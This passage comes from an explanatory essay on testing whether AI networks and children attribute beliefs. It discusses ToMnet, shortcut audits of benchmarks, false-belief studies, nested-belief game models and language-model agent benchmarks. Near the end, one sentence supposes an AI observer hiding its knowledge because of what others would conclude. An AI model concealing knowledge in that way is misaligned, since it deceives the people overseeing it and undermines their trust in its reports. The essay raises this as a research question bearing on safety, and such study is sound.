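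A more modest reading is that ToMnet learned that distant changes don't matter. The targets' window is a fixed square, so for targets with the same window, the swaps that are "too far away" and the swaps that are "out of sight" are the same swaps. Tests with these targets alone therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They trained ToMnet on targets with windows of different sizes, so it had to infer from past behavior how far each one could see. A target with a nine-by-nine window can see a swap three squares away, but one with a three-by-three window can't. ToMnet's predictions reflected this difference, so it wasn't applying the same distance rule to every target. It could have been using a rule that adjusts the distance for each target, but such a rule is close to a representation of what each target can see.

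The distance rule has another problem. When nothing moves, the target still turns back for a blue object outside its window, so an observer that predicts this has to use the position of something distant. It could use the object's present position or its position when the target passed it. If ToMnet had used the present position, a distant swap should have changed its prediction considerably. The small effect suggests that it relied on what the target had passed earlier. This argument assumes that ToMnet expected the target to turn back. The measure is relative, so an observer that gave "left" a probability of only 0.2 both with and without the swap would also show no reduction.

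ToMnet relied on the past even though objects never moved during its training, plausibly because many of the targets it trained on didn't know where their favorite object was. A target that hadn't yet seen the object had to search for it, while one that had could go straight back. To predict both, ToMnet had to track whether the object had been inside the target's window. Once it did that, it may have needed little else to predict a target with a false belief.

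If so, the swap-free result is good evidence that ToMnet did not learn a special rule from watching mistaken targets. The result doesn't count against the clear-line rule, which in these mazes is that the target heads for the last place where its favorite object was inside its window, because that rule fits the swap-free training perfectly and also gives the right answer after a swap.

### Predicting what a target would report

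Behavior reveals only the beliefs that affect what the target does. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore gave the targets a second output, which reported where they believed each object was. For each object, it gave 122 probabilities, one for each of the 121 squares and one for the object being gone. The targets learned to make these reports as accurate as possible, so a false report came from something they had failed to see.

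ToMnet then learned to predict the reports from the targets' behavior. It correctly predicted that targets with smaller windows would report more false beliefs after a swap. It also predicted that a target's report would change if the target could see the swap and stay the same otherwise.

This may not be explicit belief attribution, though it looks like it, because the targets' reports did not drive their actions. Both came from the same memory, and a researcher could have deleted the reporting output without changing any of the moves. So in predicting the reports, ToMnet was predicting one more of the targets' outputs.

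ToMnet's own design has the same gap. In a goal-and-belief observer, the predicted action $\hat a$ depends on the attributed goal and belief, so $\hat a=h(\hat g,\hat b)$. In ToMnet, the predicted action and the predicted report are separate outputs of shared layers $z$:

$$\hat a=h_1(z),\qquad \hat b=h_2(z).$$

Changing $\hat b$ would not change $\hat a$. The shared layers may still contain something that works as an attributed belief and feeds both outputs, but accurate reports don't establish this.

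The method also needs someone to supply the right answers during training. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this will scale, because people can't see each other's beliefs directly. They suggest that people might learn from their own mental states, which they can partly access.

### Tests that a short rule can pass

*Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) argues that shortcuts threaten nearly all research of this kind. Training only pushes a network to score well, so the network can learn a simple rule if that is enough. The paper's main example is a simulated version of the chimpanzee food competitions, in which a subordinate agent learned to take food when a dominant agent could not see it and to leave it alone when the dominant could. The positions of the two agents and the food, together with the direction the dominant faces, are enough to decide every case, so the subordinate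 could succeed without taking the dominant's perspective.

They make the same criticism of networks that watch a simulated false-belief test, where positions and distances may be enough. They call these potential shortcuts and don't claim to have shown that any network used one. They also point out that adults use shortcuts when busy with something else, so using one doesn't make an observer unlike a person.

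Any observer needs the dominant agent's position and orientation to work out what that agent can see, so using them is not evidence of a shortcut. But the task only requires the subordinate to use what the dominant can see to decide when to stay away from food, so a rule for that decision is enough. Such a rule would no longer be enough if the subordinate also had to remember what the dominant saw earlier or help the dominant find food it had missed.

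*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found shortcuts in four of eight collections of theory-of-mind questions for language models. A language model proposed simple rules that might give the right answers, and the researchers turned each rule into a small program and ran it on questions it had not been based on. They counted a rule as a plausible shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked for telltale wording, such as correct answers that tend to be longer.

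The worst case was Hi-ToM, a collection whose questions include long chains such as what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks. One rule was to answer with the object's location when the first person in the chain left the room. This rule gave the correct answer to 95 percent of all questions and 99 percent of those with the longest chains, even though it ignores everyone else in the chain. For a question about a single person's belief, the same rule is much less of a shortcut, since it gives the place where that person last saw the object.

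Zhong and colleagues also tested a three-billion-parameter model before and after training it on such questions. Its score on ExploreToM, another of the flagged collections, rose from 49.5 to 96.4 percent, but its score on Hi-ToM, a similar test it had not trained on, fell from 38.5 to 32.5 percent.

They found that questions about beliefs were especially prone to shortcuts, and questions about intentions less so. Many belief questions only require keeping track of who was in the room when something moved. This is a problem for treating false belief as the leading criterion, although a comparison of eight collections can't show that the finding holds for belief questions in general. Passing the audit also doesn't prove that a collection is free of shortcuts, because the audit tests only rules that a language model generates. These results don't show that ToMnet used a shortcut, but they do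 show that a skeptic can specify a rule in advance and measure how well it performs.

### Expecting a mistake without attributing a belief

A very different shortcut comes from research on children. In *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (2021), Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues argue that most four- and five-year-olds pass false-belief tests without understanding false beliefs. On their account, these children use two rules:

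1. Someone who sees a thing knows about it, and someone who doesn't see it doesn't know.
2. Someone who knows acts correctly, and someone who doesn't know acts incorrectly.

In one version of the test, a boy called Maxi is out when his mother moves his chocolate from cupboard A to cupboard B. A child using these rules reasons that when Maxi comes back, he can't see the chocolate, so he doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong cupboard. The chocolate is in B and there are only two cupboards, so the child correctly answers that Maxi will look in A, without considering where Maxi thinks the chocolate is.

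The child predicts wrongly when Maxi has a true belief. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to B, goes out, and comes back. The cupboard is closed, so he still can't see the chocolate. According to the two rules, he doesn't know where it is and will look in A. The rules don't include memory, because on this account the child thinks people stop knowing where something is when they can no longer see it.

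Many children do this. Those under four tend to say that Maxi will look where the chocolate is, so they pass when his belief is true and fail when it is false. From about four, children tend to pass when his belief is false and start to fail when it is true. They don't reliably pass both until they are eight to ten. If children simply acquired the concept of belief at four, we would not expect them to get worse at the easier question, where his belief is true.

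### Why children fail the easier question

Another explanation, from Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues, is that the question is too easy. The child, the experimenter and Maxi have all watched the chocolate move, so they all know where it is. Adults normally ask where someone thinks a thing is only if that person could be wrong, so an older child looks for a catch. Younger children take the question literally and answer correctly.

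Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. In the story, a cat watches someone move a flower from one box to another. In some versions the cat leaves and comes back, which should make a child who uses the two rules expect the cat to make a mistake. In others it stays, and the experimenter reminds the child of what the cat saw. The researchers also varied whether the cat was the only animal in the story or appeared with a cow that had missed the move. With the cow present, it makes more sense to ask about the cat, because one of the two animals really is wrong.

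The main analysis covered the 117 children who had passed an ordinary false-belief test. When the cat was alone and left the scene, they answered correctly only 20 percent of the time. In the other three versions they did better than chance. Most of these results fit both explanations, but the version in which the cat leaves and a cow is also present distinguishes them better. Neither animal can see the flower on returning, so the two rules predict that both animals will get it wrong. The children mostly gave the right answer for each, expecting the cat to find the flower and the cow to look in the old box.

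Fabricius replied in 2026 that older children had produced this result. In his reanalysis, children of about four and a half did no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that he included children who had failed the ordinary false-belief test, while the dispute is about children who pass it. They say that every age group among the children who had passed got at least 75 percent right.

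Their choice of children seems right, because the puzzle is about children who pass with false beliefs and fail with true ones. But the 165 children were split evenly across four versions and four age groups, which left only about ten children of each age per version, even before exclusions. They also concede that their preregistered plan didn't spell out this analysis. Their result is a serious problem for the claim that four-year-olds have no concept of belief, but it is compatible with the milder view, which they allow, that children have the concept and sometimes use the two rules anyway.

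The explanation that the questions are odd doesn't apply to ToMnet, which makes predictions at every step without anyone asking. If a network of that kind failed on true beliefs, the failure would need another explanation. Odd questions might explain the same failure in a language model, because it learned from text in which people seldom ask about the obvious.

### Four situations that separate the observers

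These rules suggest improving the two-box test by adding a third box in the middle that always stays empty. The food starts in the left box and moves to the right one, and all the boxes are closed when the observer makes its prediction. An observer that merely expects a mistake can no longer find the right answer by elimination, because two boxes are now empty.

| Situation | Goal-only | "It goes where it last had a clear line to the food" | "Not seeing means getting it wrong" | Goal-and-belief |
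|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: the target is away during the move | right | left | left or middle | left |
| True belief: the target watches the move, leaves and returns | right | right | left or middle | right |
| Ignorance: the target never saw the food | right | no prediction | left or middle | any box |
| Two looks: the target watches everything but takes one item for two | right | right | right | left |

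The true-belief situation reveals an observer that expects a mistake from anyone who has been away. The ignorance situation does too, because a target that knows nothing will guess and should find the food a third of the time. Fabricius and colleagues report that the children they tested didn't distinguish between someone with a false belief and someone with no belief. But their results with three options varied widely with small changes in procedure, so adding a third box doesn't guarantee a reliable test with children.

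The last situation involves believing something under a description. Suppose the food is blue on one side and red on the other, and the target wants something blue. The target sees the food go into the left box with the blue side showing. The experimenter then takes it out with the red side showing and puts it in the right box. The target watches all of this but doesn't know that the blue thing and the red thing are the same, so it should go left. An observer that only tracks when the target had a clear line to the food will expect it to go right, because only the color of the food's other side was ever hidden from the target.

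Children usually pass the standard test at four or five, but have failed many tasks of this kind until six or seven. With a simpler task, though, psychologists found that the two abilities emerged together. Butterfill and Apperly's minimal observer should fail here, because it represents a relation between the target, an object and a place, and cannot represent how the object looks to the target.

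A skeptic can always adapt the clear-line rule, for example to "the last place where something blue was in plain view." But the adapted rule has to fit the observer's training. If no object in training had two colors, the skeptic must explain why the observer learned a rule about appearance rather than about objects. Combining these situations with the goggles test, in which the observer knows a screen only from its own experience, would rule out more of these rules.

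For ToMnet, the most useful change would be to separate distance from sight. Walls could hide some nearby swaps from the targets, and long corridors could leave some distant ones visible. An observer that relied only on distance would then be wrong in both cases. ToMnet's existing tests are stronger than a two-box test in one respect. A target on an open grid can go wrong in many ways, so an observer that expects a mistake can't infer from that alone which way the target will go.

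### Tracking knowledge before belief

*Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes children's understanding of mental states as progressing gradually from basic desires to false beliefs. Some philosophers argue that an observer can have a genuine theory of mind without understanding false beliefs, if it represents what others know. They call this a factive theory of mind, because one can only know facts.

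The usual reply is the three philosophers' point about Sarah, that she could have predicted the actor from her own view of the situation. But this reply works only when the observer has the relevant knowledge. Suppose that it doesn't know which of two boxes holds the food, and that a target that looked inside both now goes left. If informed targets pick the right box nine times in ten, the observer should now think that the food is on the left with probability

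$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9.$$

If the target never looked and picks at random, the probability should stay at 0.5. An observer that follows informed targets and ignores uninformed ones is treating the target's knowledge as different from its own, since it has no view of its own on this question to rely on. This meets the condition of telling the two states apart, and no false belief is needed.

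Such a test would suit networks well, but it couldn't be run on ToMnet, which always saw the whole grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this an important limit of their experiments, since people often have to work out what someone else knows that they don't. A skeptic can attribute success on the test to a rule, such as following whoever faced an open box, but this objection is no stronger against tests of knowledge than against tests of false belief.

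Some evidence also suggests that children understand ignorance before false belief. Fabricius and colleagues describe experiments in which most children could say what another person sees by age three and what another person knows by age four. In their later studies, the gap between understanding ignorance and understanding false belief was longer than earlier research had suggested.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a child at this stage. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* says that reasoning about who has seen what involves no attribution of intentions, desires or beliefs. Fabricius and colleagues call it a theory of mind, though one without the idea that minds represent the world. Their description fits the rules better, because the reasoning includes "she doesn't know," which is about the other person. So even if they are right that four-year-olds have no concept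 of belief, those children still have a model of other minds.

### The record with infants

For some years, infants seemed able to pass false-belief tests long before they could answer questions. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone who had not seen a toy being moved reached for where it actually was. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance toward where a mistaken person would search. These findings encouraged the idea that belief attribution needs no language and little experience. Rabinowitz and colleagues modeled their test of ToMnet on such studies, in which researchers infer what the observer expects without asking it.

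The findings about looking in advance have replicated poorly. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues failed to reproduce the 2007 result, first with 48 two- and three-year-olds and then with 78 children aged 25 months. Southgate and Csibra then joined a larger attempt with 160 toddlers and the original videos. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), Kampis, Kármán and colleagues report that only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even when the prediction didn't depend on a false belief.

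If toddlers don't look ahead in the easy case, their looks in the hard case can't show whether they attribute beliefs. Their failure in the hard case is therefore not evidence that they don't.

ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories, tried to fix this by starting with a simpler case. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues compared an agent that knew where something was with one that didn't. They first confirmed in pilot studies that both toddlers and adults looked ahead when only the agent's goal mattered. In the main study, 703 adults distinguished between knowledge and ignorance, but 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not do so as predicted. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

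This failure is more informative, because the toddlers had looked ahead in the pilots. It also counts against the idea that tracking knowledge appears early even if tracking belief does not. But the study didn't test false beliefs, and it leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or failed to show it. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally, from a decade of such projects, that testing more infants makes it easier to detect an effect but doesn't tell researchers whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion.

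Networks that output predictions avoid part of this problem, because a researcher can read the predicted probabilities directly. But many experiments use agents that only choose actions, and their behavior is about as hard to interpret as a look. A subordinate agent that stays away from food may expect the dominant agent to take it, or may simply have learned to keep its distance.

### What failing shows

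An observer's wrong answer about a target with a false belief is worth interpreting only if the observer answers correctly about an informed target. If it fails both, it may not have understood the scene or may not know what the target wants. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, test ignorance as well as true and false belief in one study. The pattern of answers across these conditions is much more informative than a single score.

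An observer that always predicts the target will go to the food's real location, whether or not the target knows where the food is, behaves like the goal-only observer. This is evidence only that it doesn't use the target's beliefs in these predictions. An observer that expects both uninformed and mistaken targets to guess tracks knowledge but not belief. An observer that gets everything right except when one item has two appearances may be tracking belief in the limited way that Butterfill and Apperly describe, or it may be using the clear-line rule.

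Training also matters. If every target in training could see everything, the targets' beliefs always matched the facts, and representing the two separately would not have improved the network's predictions. Failure on a first false-belief test would then be weak evidence about whether the network could learn to do so. Results from the swap-free ToMnet suggest that the experience needed may be quite modest. It had never seen a target with a false belief about a moved object, but it had watched many that could see only part of their maze.

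## Whether the observer represents beliefs about beliefs

A target has beliefs about food and boxes, and it may also have beliefs about what others believe. Researchers classify these beliefs by order. Anne's belief that the chocolate is in the box is first-order. Her belief that Sally thinks it is in the basket is second-order, and each further "thinks that" adds one to the order.

A small change to the story of Sally and Anne turns it into a test of second-order beliefs. Anne moves the chocolate from the basket to the box while Sally is out, but Sally secretly watches through a window. Anne wants to catch Sally going for the chocolate but doesn't know that Sally saw the move, so she should wait by the basket. An observer that attributes to Anne only beliefs about the chocolate, and otherwise relies on its own knowledge of Sally, will expect Anne to wait by the box, because it knows that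 Sally will look there.

Perner and Wimmer (1985) studied second-order beliefs in children aged five to ten. According to the summary of this research in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), children understand second-order false beliefs later than first-order ones, and even adults find them much harder.

Here too, the observer can predict Anne's behavior without representing her beliefs about Sally's beliefs, by using the rule that Anne waits where the chocolate was when she last saw Sally with a clear view of it. A similar shortcut worked for most questions in Hi-ToM.

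### Models of agents that have models

Behavioral game theorists describe nested reasoning with levels. A level-$k$ player chooses its action assuming that the others reason at level $k-1$, and a level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. The levels specify what a player expects others to do, but not how it should revise those expectations as it watches them.

Interactive POMDPs fill that gap. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that sees only part of the world. The agent gives each possible state of the world a probability, updates these probabilities with every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Other agents appear in this model only as noise in how the world changes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, replaced the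 set of world states $S$ with a set of interactive states

$$IS_i = S\times M_j,$$

where $M_j$ contains the possible models of the other agent $j$. Agent $i$ now has to estimate both the state of the world and which model fits $j$.

The models are either subintentional or intentional. A subintentional model predicts $j$'s actions without using beliefs or preferences. In one example, $j$ picks each action with a fixed but unknown probability, which leads to the same counting formula that worked for ToMnet's random targets. In an intentional model, $j$ has beliefs and rewards and acts rationally on them. This distinction is close to the one between the behavior-only observer and the goal-and-belief observer, except that agent $i$ can consider both kinds of model at once and update their probabilities based on $j$'s behavior.

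The nesting starts from the bottom. With $\Delta$ for the set of probability distributions, agent $i$'s beliefs at each level are

$$b_{i,0}\in\Delta(S),\qquad b_{i,l}\in\Delta(S\times M_{j,l-1})\ \text{ for } l\ge 1.$$

At level 0, the agent has beliefs only about the world. At level 1, it can attribute first-order beliefs to $j$, and at level 2 it can attribute second-order beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which two agents each face two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the prize door, and loses 1 for listening. When it listens, it hears a growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. Suppose both agents listen once and $i$ hears a growl on the left. It is then 85 percent sure the tiger is on the left. The chance that $j$ also heard a growl on the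 left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so $i$ is 74.5 percent confident that $j$ is 85 percent sure the tiger is on the left.

Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Agent $i$ therefore needs to predict whether $j$ is about to open a door, which requires estimating how sure $j$ is of the tiger's location. After each step, $i$ uses each of its models of $j$ to predict what $j$ did, what $j$ would then have observed, and how $j$ would have updated its beliefs.

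Nested modeling takes a lot of computation. With $M$ models at every level, an agent at level $l$ has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. The nesting also has to stop at some finite level. A perfectly optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that this leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem. An agent that stops at some level may therefore mispredict an opponent that models more levels.

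### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose two players have both just played rock. A zero-order player expects the opponent to play rock again, so it plays paper. A first-order player imagines being the opponent, who has just seen rock and will therefore play paper, so it plays scissors. A second-order player assumes that the opponent is a first-order player and will play scissors, so it plays rock.

The same reasoning applies to every other pair of moves. If rock is 0, paper is 1 and scissors is 2, and counting returns to 0 after 2, each move loses to the next. Let $m$ be the player's own last move and $o$ the opponent's. The order-zero player expects $o$ and plays $o+1$. The order-one player expects $m+1$ and plays $m+2$. By the same rule, an order-one opponent would play $o+2$, so the order-two player plays $o+3$, which is $o$ again.

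| Own last move | Opponent's last move | Order zero plays | Order one plays | Order two plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | rock | paper | scissors | rock |
| rock | paper | scissors | scissors | paper |
| rock | scissors | rock | scissors | scissors |
| paper | rock | paper | rock | rock |
| paper | paper | scissors | rock | paper |
| paper | scissors | rock | rock | scissors |
| scissors | rock | paper | paper | rock |
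| scissors | paper | scissors | paper | paper |
| scissors | scissors | rock | paper | scissors |

A player that looks up its next move in one of the last three columns plays exactly like a player that reasons at that order, but it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. The order-two column always repeats the opponent's last move, so it doesn't need nine rows. A player that seems to reason about what the opponent thinks the player thinks could just be copying that move.

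Considering higher orders of reasoning doesn't help to tell them apart. An order-three player plays $m+1$, an order-four player $o+2$, an order-five player $m$, and an order-six player $o+1$, which is the order-zero rule again. No record of the moves, however long, could distinguish a player that reasons six levels deep from one that expects the opponent to repeat its last move.

### What deeper reasoning earns

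De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, built simulated players of this kind and had them compete. Their players are more flexible than the table. An order-two player makes three predictions, one for each order up to its own, and weights them by how well they have done. Its confidence $c_1$ in the order-one prediction starts at zero, and after each round it becomes

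$$c_1 \leftarrow \begin{cases}\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,c_1 & \text{if the prediction was right,}\\ (1-\lambda)\,c_1 & \text{if it was wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The learning speed $\lambda$ also determines how quickly the player forgets old moves. At $\lambda=1$, it expects the latest move to be repeated. A table is then still enough to describe an order-one player that can fall back on order zero, but it must be larger, with 27 rows for the player's own last two moves and the opponent's last one.

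In rock-paper-scissors, order-one players beat order-zero players at almost any learning speed above 0.1, and won nearly every round when both learned fast. Order-two players did almost as well against order-one players. Order-three players beat order-two players only narrowly, and at order four the faster learner tended to win regardless of order. Because three moves allow only three different predictions, de Weerd and colleagues repeated the contest with five moves, but order-three players still gained little.

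The pattern also held in a bidding game in which each player has five tokens, numbered 1 to 5, and can use each only once. Order-three agents averaged more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, only against opponents that didn't learn. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reports similar diminishing returns beyond order two when agents trade.

These simulations show that some competitive games reward second-order attribution, so training on such a game could in principle produce it. They didn't test whether it would, because the designers built each order of attribution into the players. The results also suggest that a network may learn nothing beyond second-order attribution because higher orders would improve its performance only a little.

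Simulated players can also be used to measure how people reason, as in *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* (Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond, 2018). Any such estimate depends on which simple strategies it includes as alternative explanations. If it left out copying, a person who copies would look like an order-two reasoner.

### Training a network on nested beliefs

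In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) trained networks to form nested beliefs. In their main game, Running with Scissors, two players walk around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors. Each does best by collecting whatever beats the other's collection, which it can't see.

A recurrent network first learned to predict, from the agent's own observations, how many of each item the players had collected. The researchers chose these counts by hand and supplied the true values after each game. The agent also received the opponent's observations after the game, and ran its own network on them to compute what it would have believed in the opponent's place. It then learned to predict that belief from its own observations alone. The agent therefore learned to attribute its own belief from another position, much as in Self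 Other-Modeling, rather than the opponent's actual internal state.

Agents with belief training earned more than agents of the same size without it, and more than agents trained to predict the opponent's actions and observations. This does not by itself show that belief attribution is better than behavior prediction, because the researchers had specified which hidden facts the belief-trained agents should track, and the game depends on those facts. When belief-trained agents competed with each other, those that modeled the opponent's beliefs as well as the hidden counts did better than those that modeled only the counts.

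The agents without belief training also had a belief decoder, but its errors didn't change the rest of the network, so it worked as a probe. Across agents, lower decoding error went with higher reward. This is only a correlation, since better players may see more of what the opponent collects.

The opponent's beliefs in the first game are about item counts, so none of this involves beliefs about beliefs, but a second game does. One player faces the two doors and listens, and half the time hears a growl that reveals which door the tiger is behind. A second player stands farther away and hears whether there was a growl, but not which side it came from. The second player earns a reward for correctly guessing whether the first will now open a door or listen again.

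After a growl the first player is certain where the tiger is, and after silence it has no idea, but in both cases the tiger is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the second player learns from one guess at a time, drawn from the first player's belief, it can't tell knowledge from ignorance. It can if it learns from ten guesses at once, because the probability that all ten are "left" is 0.5 after a growl and $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, after silence. Agents that learned from ten guesses solved the game, while agents that learned from one failed badly. Moreno and colleagues found the same for a third player, which had to represent what the second believes about the first player's beliefs.

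The second player can solve its task by guessing "open" after a growl and "listen" after silence, which an ordinary network could have learned to do. In this experiment, the part of the network that chose actions received only samples from the belief model, so it had to use the nested belief. The experiment is good evidence that a network can represent second-order beliefs and act on them when its training explicitly specifies them. It wasn't designed to test whether a network would form them without such training.

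### Language-model agents in a household

Juneja and colleagues test whether language models can use what they know about others' knowledge. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent knows things the others don't, is barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages. They write $K_a(\phi)$ for "agent $a$ knows that $\phi$" and measure a task's depth by how many of these are nested. At depth 2, one agent has to know what another knows. At depth 3, which covers 109 of the tasks, an agent has to know what a second agent knows about a third agent's knowledge.

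Each of seven models attempted every task three times. On the hard half of the benchmark, no model solved any task all three times. The models answered 45.0 percent of questions about what their partners knew. The table gives the average success rate per attempt.

| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
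| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably act on it. The results on the hard tasks fit this conclusion, but those on the standard tasks don't. On the standard tasks, only two of the seven models did better on the questions than on the tasks themselves, and Gemini-Pro and Gemini-Flash did clearly worse. The generator for the hard tasks also took 90 percent of its examples from tasks that models had failed, so the low scores on those tasks are partly by design. The hard and standard sets each contain 150 tasks, but the overall rates for solving a task in all three attempts are multiples of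 2.5 percent, which would fit a sample of 40.

In one failed task, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on but spent its first turns on other jobs. A partner guessed the wrong cabinet and passed the guess on to a third agent, who put the frame there. By the time the first agent sent the right answer, the third had no messages left and the episode was nearly over. Every task had passed a check that agents could solve it if they all had full information, so the task itself was probably not the problem. Juneja and colleagues attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to this sort of breakdown.

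The agent with the cabinet failed to account for what its partner didn't know, which is a first-order failure. The scores are weak evidence about second-order beliefs in particular, because a task counts as solved once the objects are in the right places, even if no agent knows what any other agent knows, and because the models had trouble at every depth of nesting. The tasks also concern only knowledge and ignorance, so an agent never has to represent a false belief about a belief.

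### Choosing how deep to go

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that theory of mind has two steps. The first is to decide whether to reason about other minds at all and to what depth $k$, and the second is to draw the right inference at that depth. In their view, a question such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" tests only the second step, because its wording already specifies how many minds to consider. They write this step as finding $P(Y\mid do(\text{depth}=k), X)$, where $X$ is the situation, $Y$ is the answer and "do" means that the depth is already fixed.

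Models were asked only which order, or depth, of reasoning each question required in Hi-ToM and in FANToM, a set of questions about conversations. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, and GPT-4o-mini did well. A wrong answer about beliefs on these tests is therefore more likely to come from faulty inference than from choosing the wrong depth, and a right answer is no evidence that the model could have chosen the depth itself.

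The choice of order matters because a deeper reasoner can lose to a shallower one. In rock-paper-scissors, after both players choose rock, an order-zero player plays paper next and an order-two player plays rock, so the order-two player loses. If both stick to their order, the order-two player ties the next round, loses the one after, and keeps alternating between ties and losses. It would win every round against an order-one player. The players that de Weerd and colleagues built avoid this pattern because they use confidence weights to choose their order, and confidence in a higher order grows only when the lower ones have predicted wrongly.

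Wagner and colleagues point out that, outside such games, an agent that reasons too shallowly can miss someone's bad intentions, and one that reasons too deeply can suspect a partner who means no harm. They also concede that there may be no single correct depth when an agent faces a mixed group.

A test of the whole ability to attribute beliefs should let the observer choose how many levels of belief to represent. That choice matters less when judging what the observer can represent. If an observer can represent second-order beliefs but fails to do so when it should, it has a problem of control, and its failure doesn't show that it lacks the representation.

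### How much the criterion should count

Second-order attribution is much too strict a condition for having models of minds. An observer that represents what Sally wants and where she thinks the chocolate is has a model of Sally's mind, even if it can't represent what Anne thinks Sally believes. If second-order attribution were required, most four-year-olds would have no theory of mind. Failure on second-order tests is therefore almost no evidence that an observer lacks models of minds.

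Skilled play isn't good evidence of whether a player represents beliefs about beliefs. A player that picks rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, breaks even on average against any opponent. When both players do this, the game is at equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy. Playing this way takes no recursion. De Weerd and colleagues show that fully rational players, who can reason about each other to any depth, also end up choosing at random in the bidding game. Their play would then look the same as that of players who choose at random without any recursion.

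But random play can't exploit anyone. In programming competitions it earned only average scores, whereas the champion of 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the fact that they might be doing the same to it. Success against opponents that adapt is therefore better evidence than avoiding defeat.

The criterion matters most, and bears on safety, when the beliefs are about the observer itself. Some of these beliefs are only first-order, such as an opponent's expectation of what the observer will do, which an order-one player already represents. But an observer that hides its knowledge because of what others would conclude has to represent their beliefs about its own beliefs.

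A variation on rock-paper-scissors could test whether an observer represents beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the opponent plays scissors in the open and then rock behind a screen, but the screen has a hole that only the observer knows about. An order-two observer should reason that the opponent thinks the observer last saw scissors, expects the observer to answer with rock, and will play paper, so the observer should play scissors. Without the screen, the observer should play rock. A player that copies the last move it saw would play rock both times.

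If the observer has experienced screens only first-hand, as in the goggles test, a skeptic can't easily fix the copying rule by adding "unless there was a screen."

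## Whether editing a represented goal or belief changes the prediction

Tests of first- and second-order belief change what the observer sees and check what it predicts. When the observer is a network, a researcher can instead keep the input fixed and change the internal variable that supposedly represents the target's belief.

Write $\hat b$ for this variable, $g$ for the goal that the observer attributes to the target, and $x$ for the input. The researcher sets $\hat b$ to a new value $b'$ and lets the rest of the network recompute its output. The criterion requires that

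$$P_{\hat b\,\leftarrow\,b'}(a\mid x)\;\approx\;P(a\mid g,\,b').$$

The left side is the network's prediction after the edit, and the right side is how a target with that goal and the new belief would act. For a goal variable, the researcher edits the goal and holds the belief fixed.

Suppose an observer in the two-box test represents the target as wanting the food and believing it is on the left, and gives a probability of 0.9 that the target will go left. If the researcher changes the attributed belief to "on the right", that probability should fall to 0.1. If the observer represents the target as having no interest in food, the probability should be 0.5 both before and after the edit. The edit should also leave the observer's own belief about the food unchanged, so if the observer then has to fetch the food itself, it should still go to the box where the food is. If it goes to the wrong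 box, the researcher has probably edited the observer's own belief instead of the one it attributes to the target.

### Information that a network does not use

A linear probe can't show whether a represented goal or belief affects the prediction, because a network may contain information that has no effect on its output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives an example from another subject, testing three language models on questions about cause and effect whose correct answers go against common sense. Probes could read the direction of causation from the activations with an accuracy of at least 0.94, even though the models confidently gave wrong yes-or-no answers. When the models chose between options labeled A and B instead, their accuracy was close to 1.

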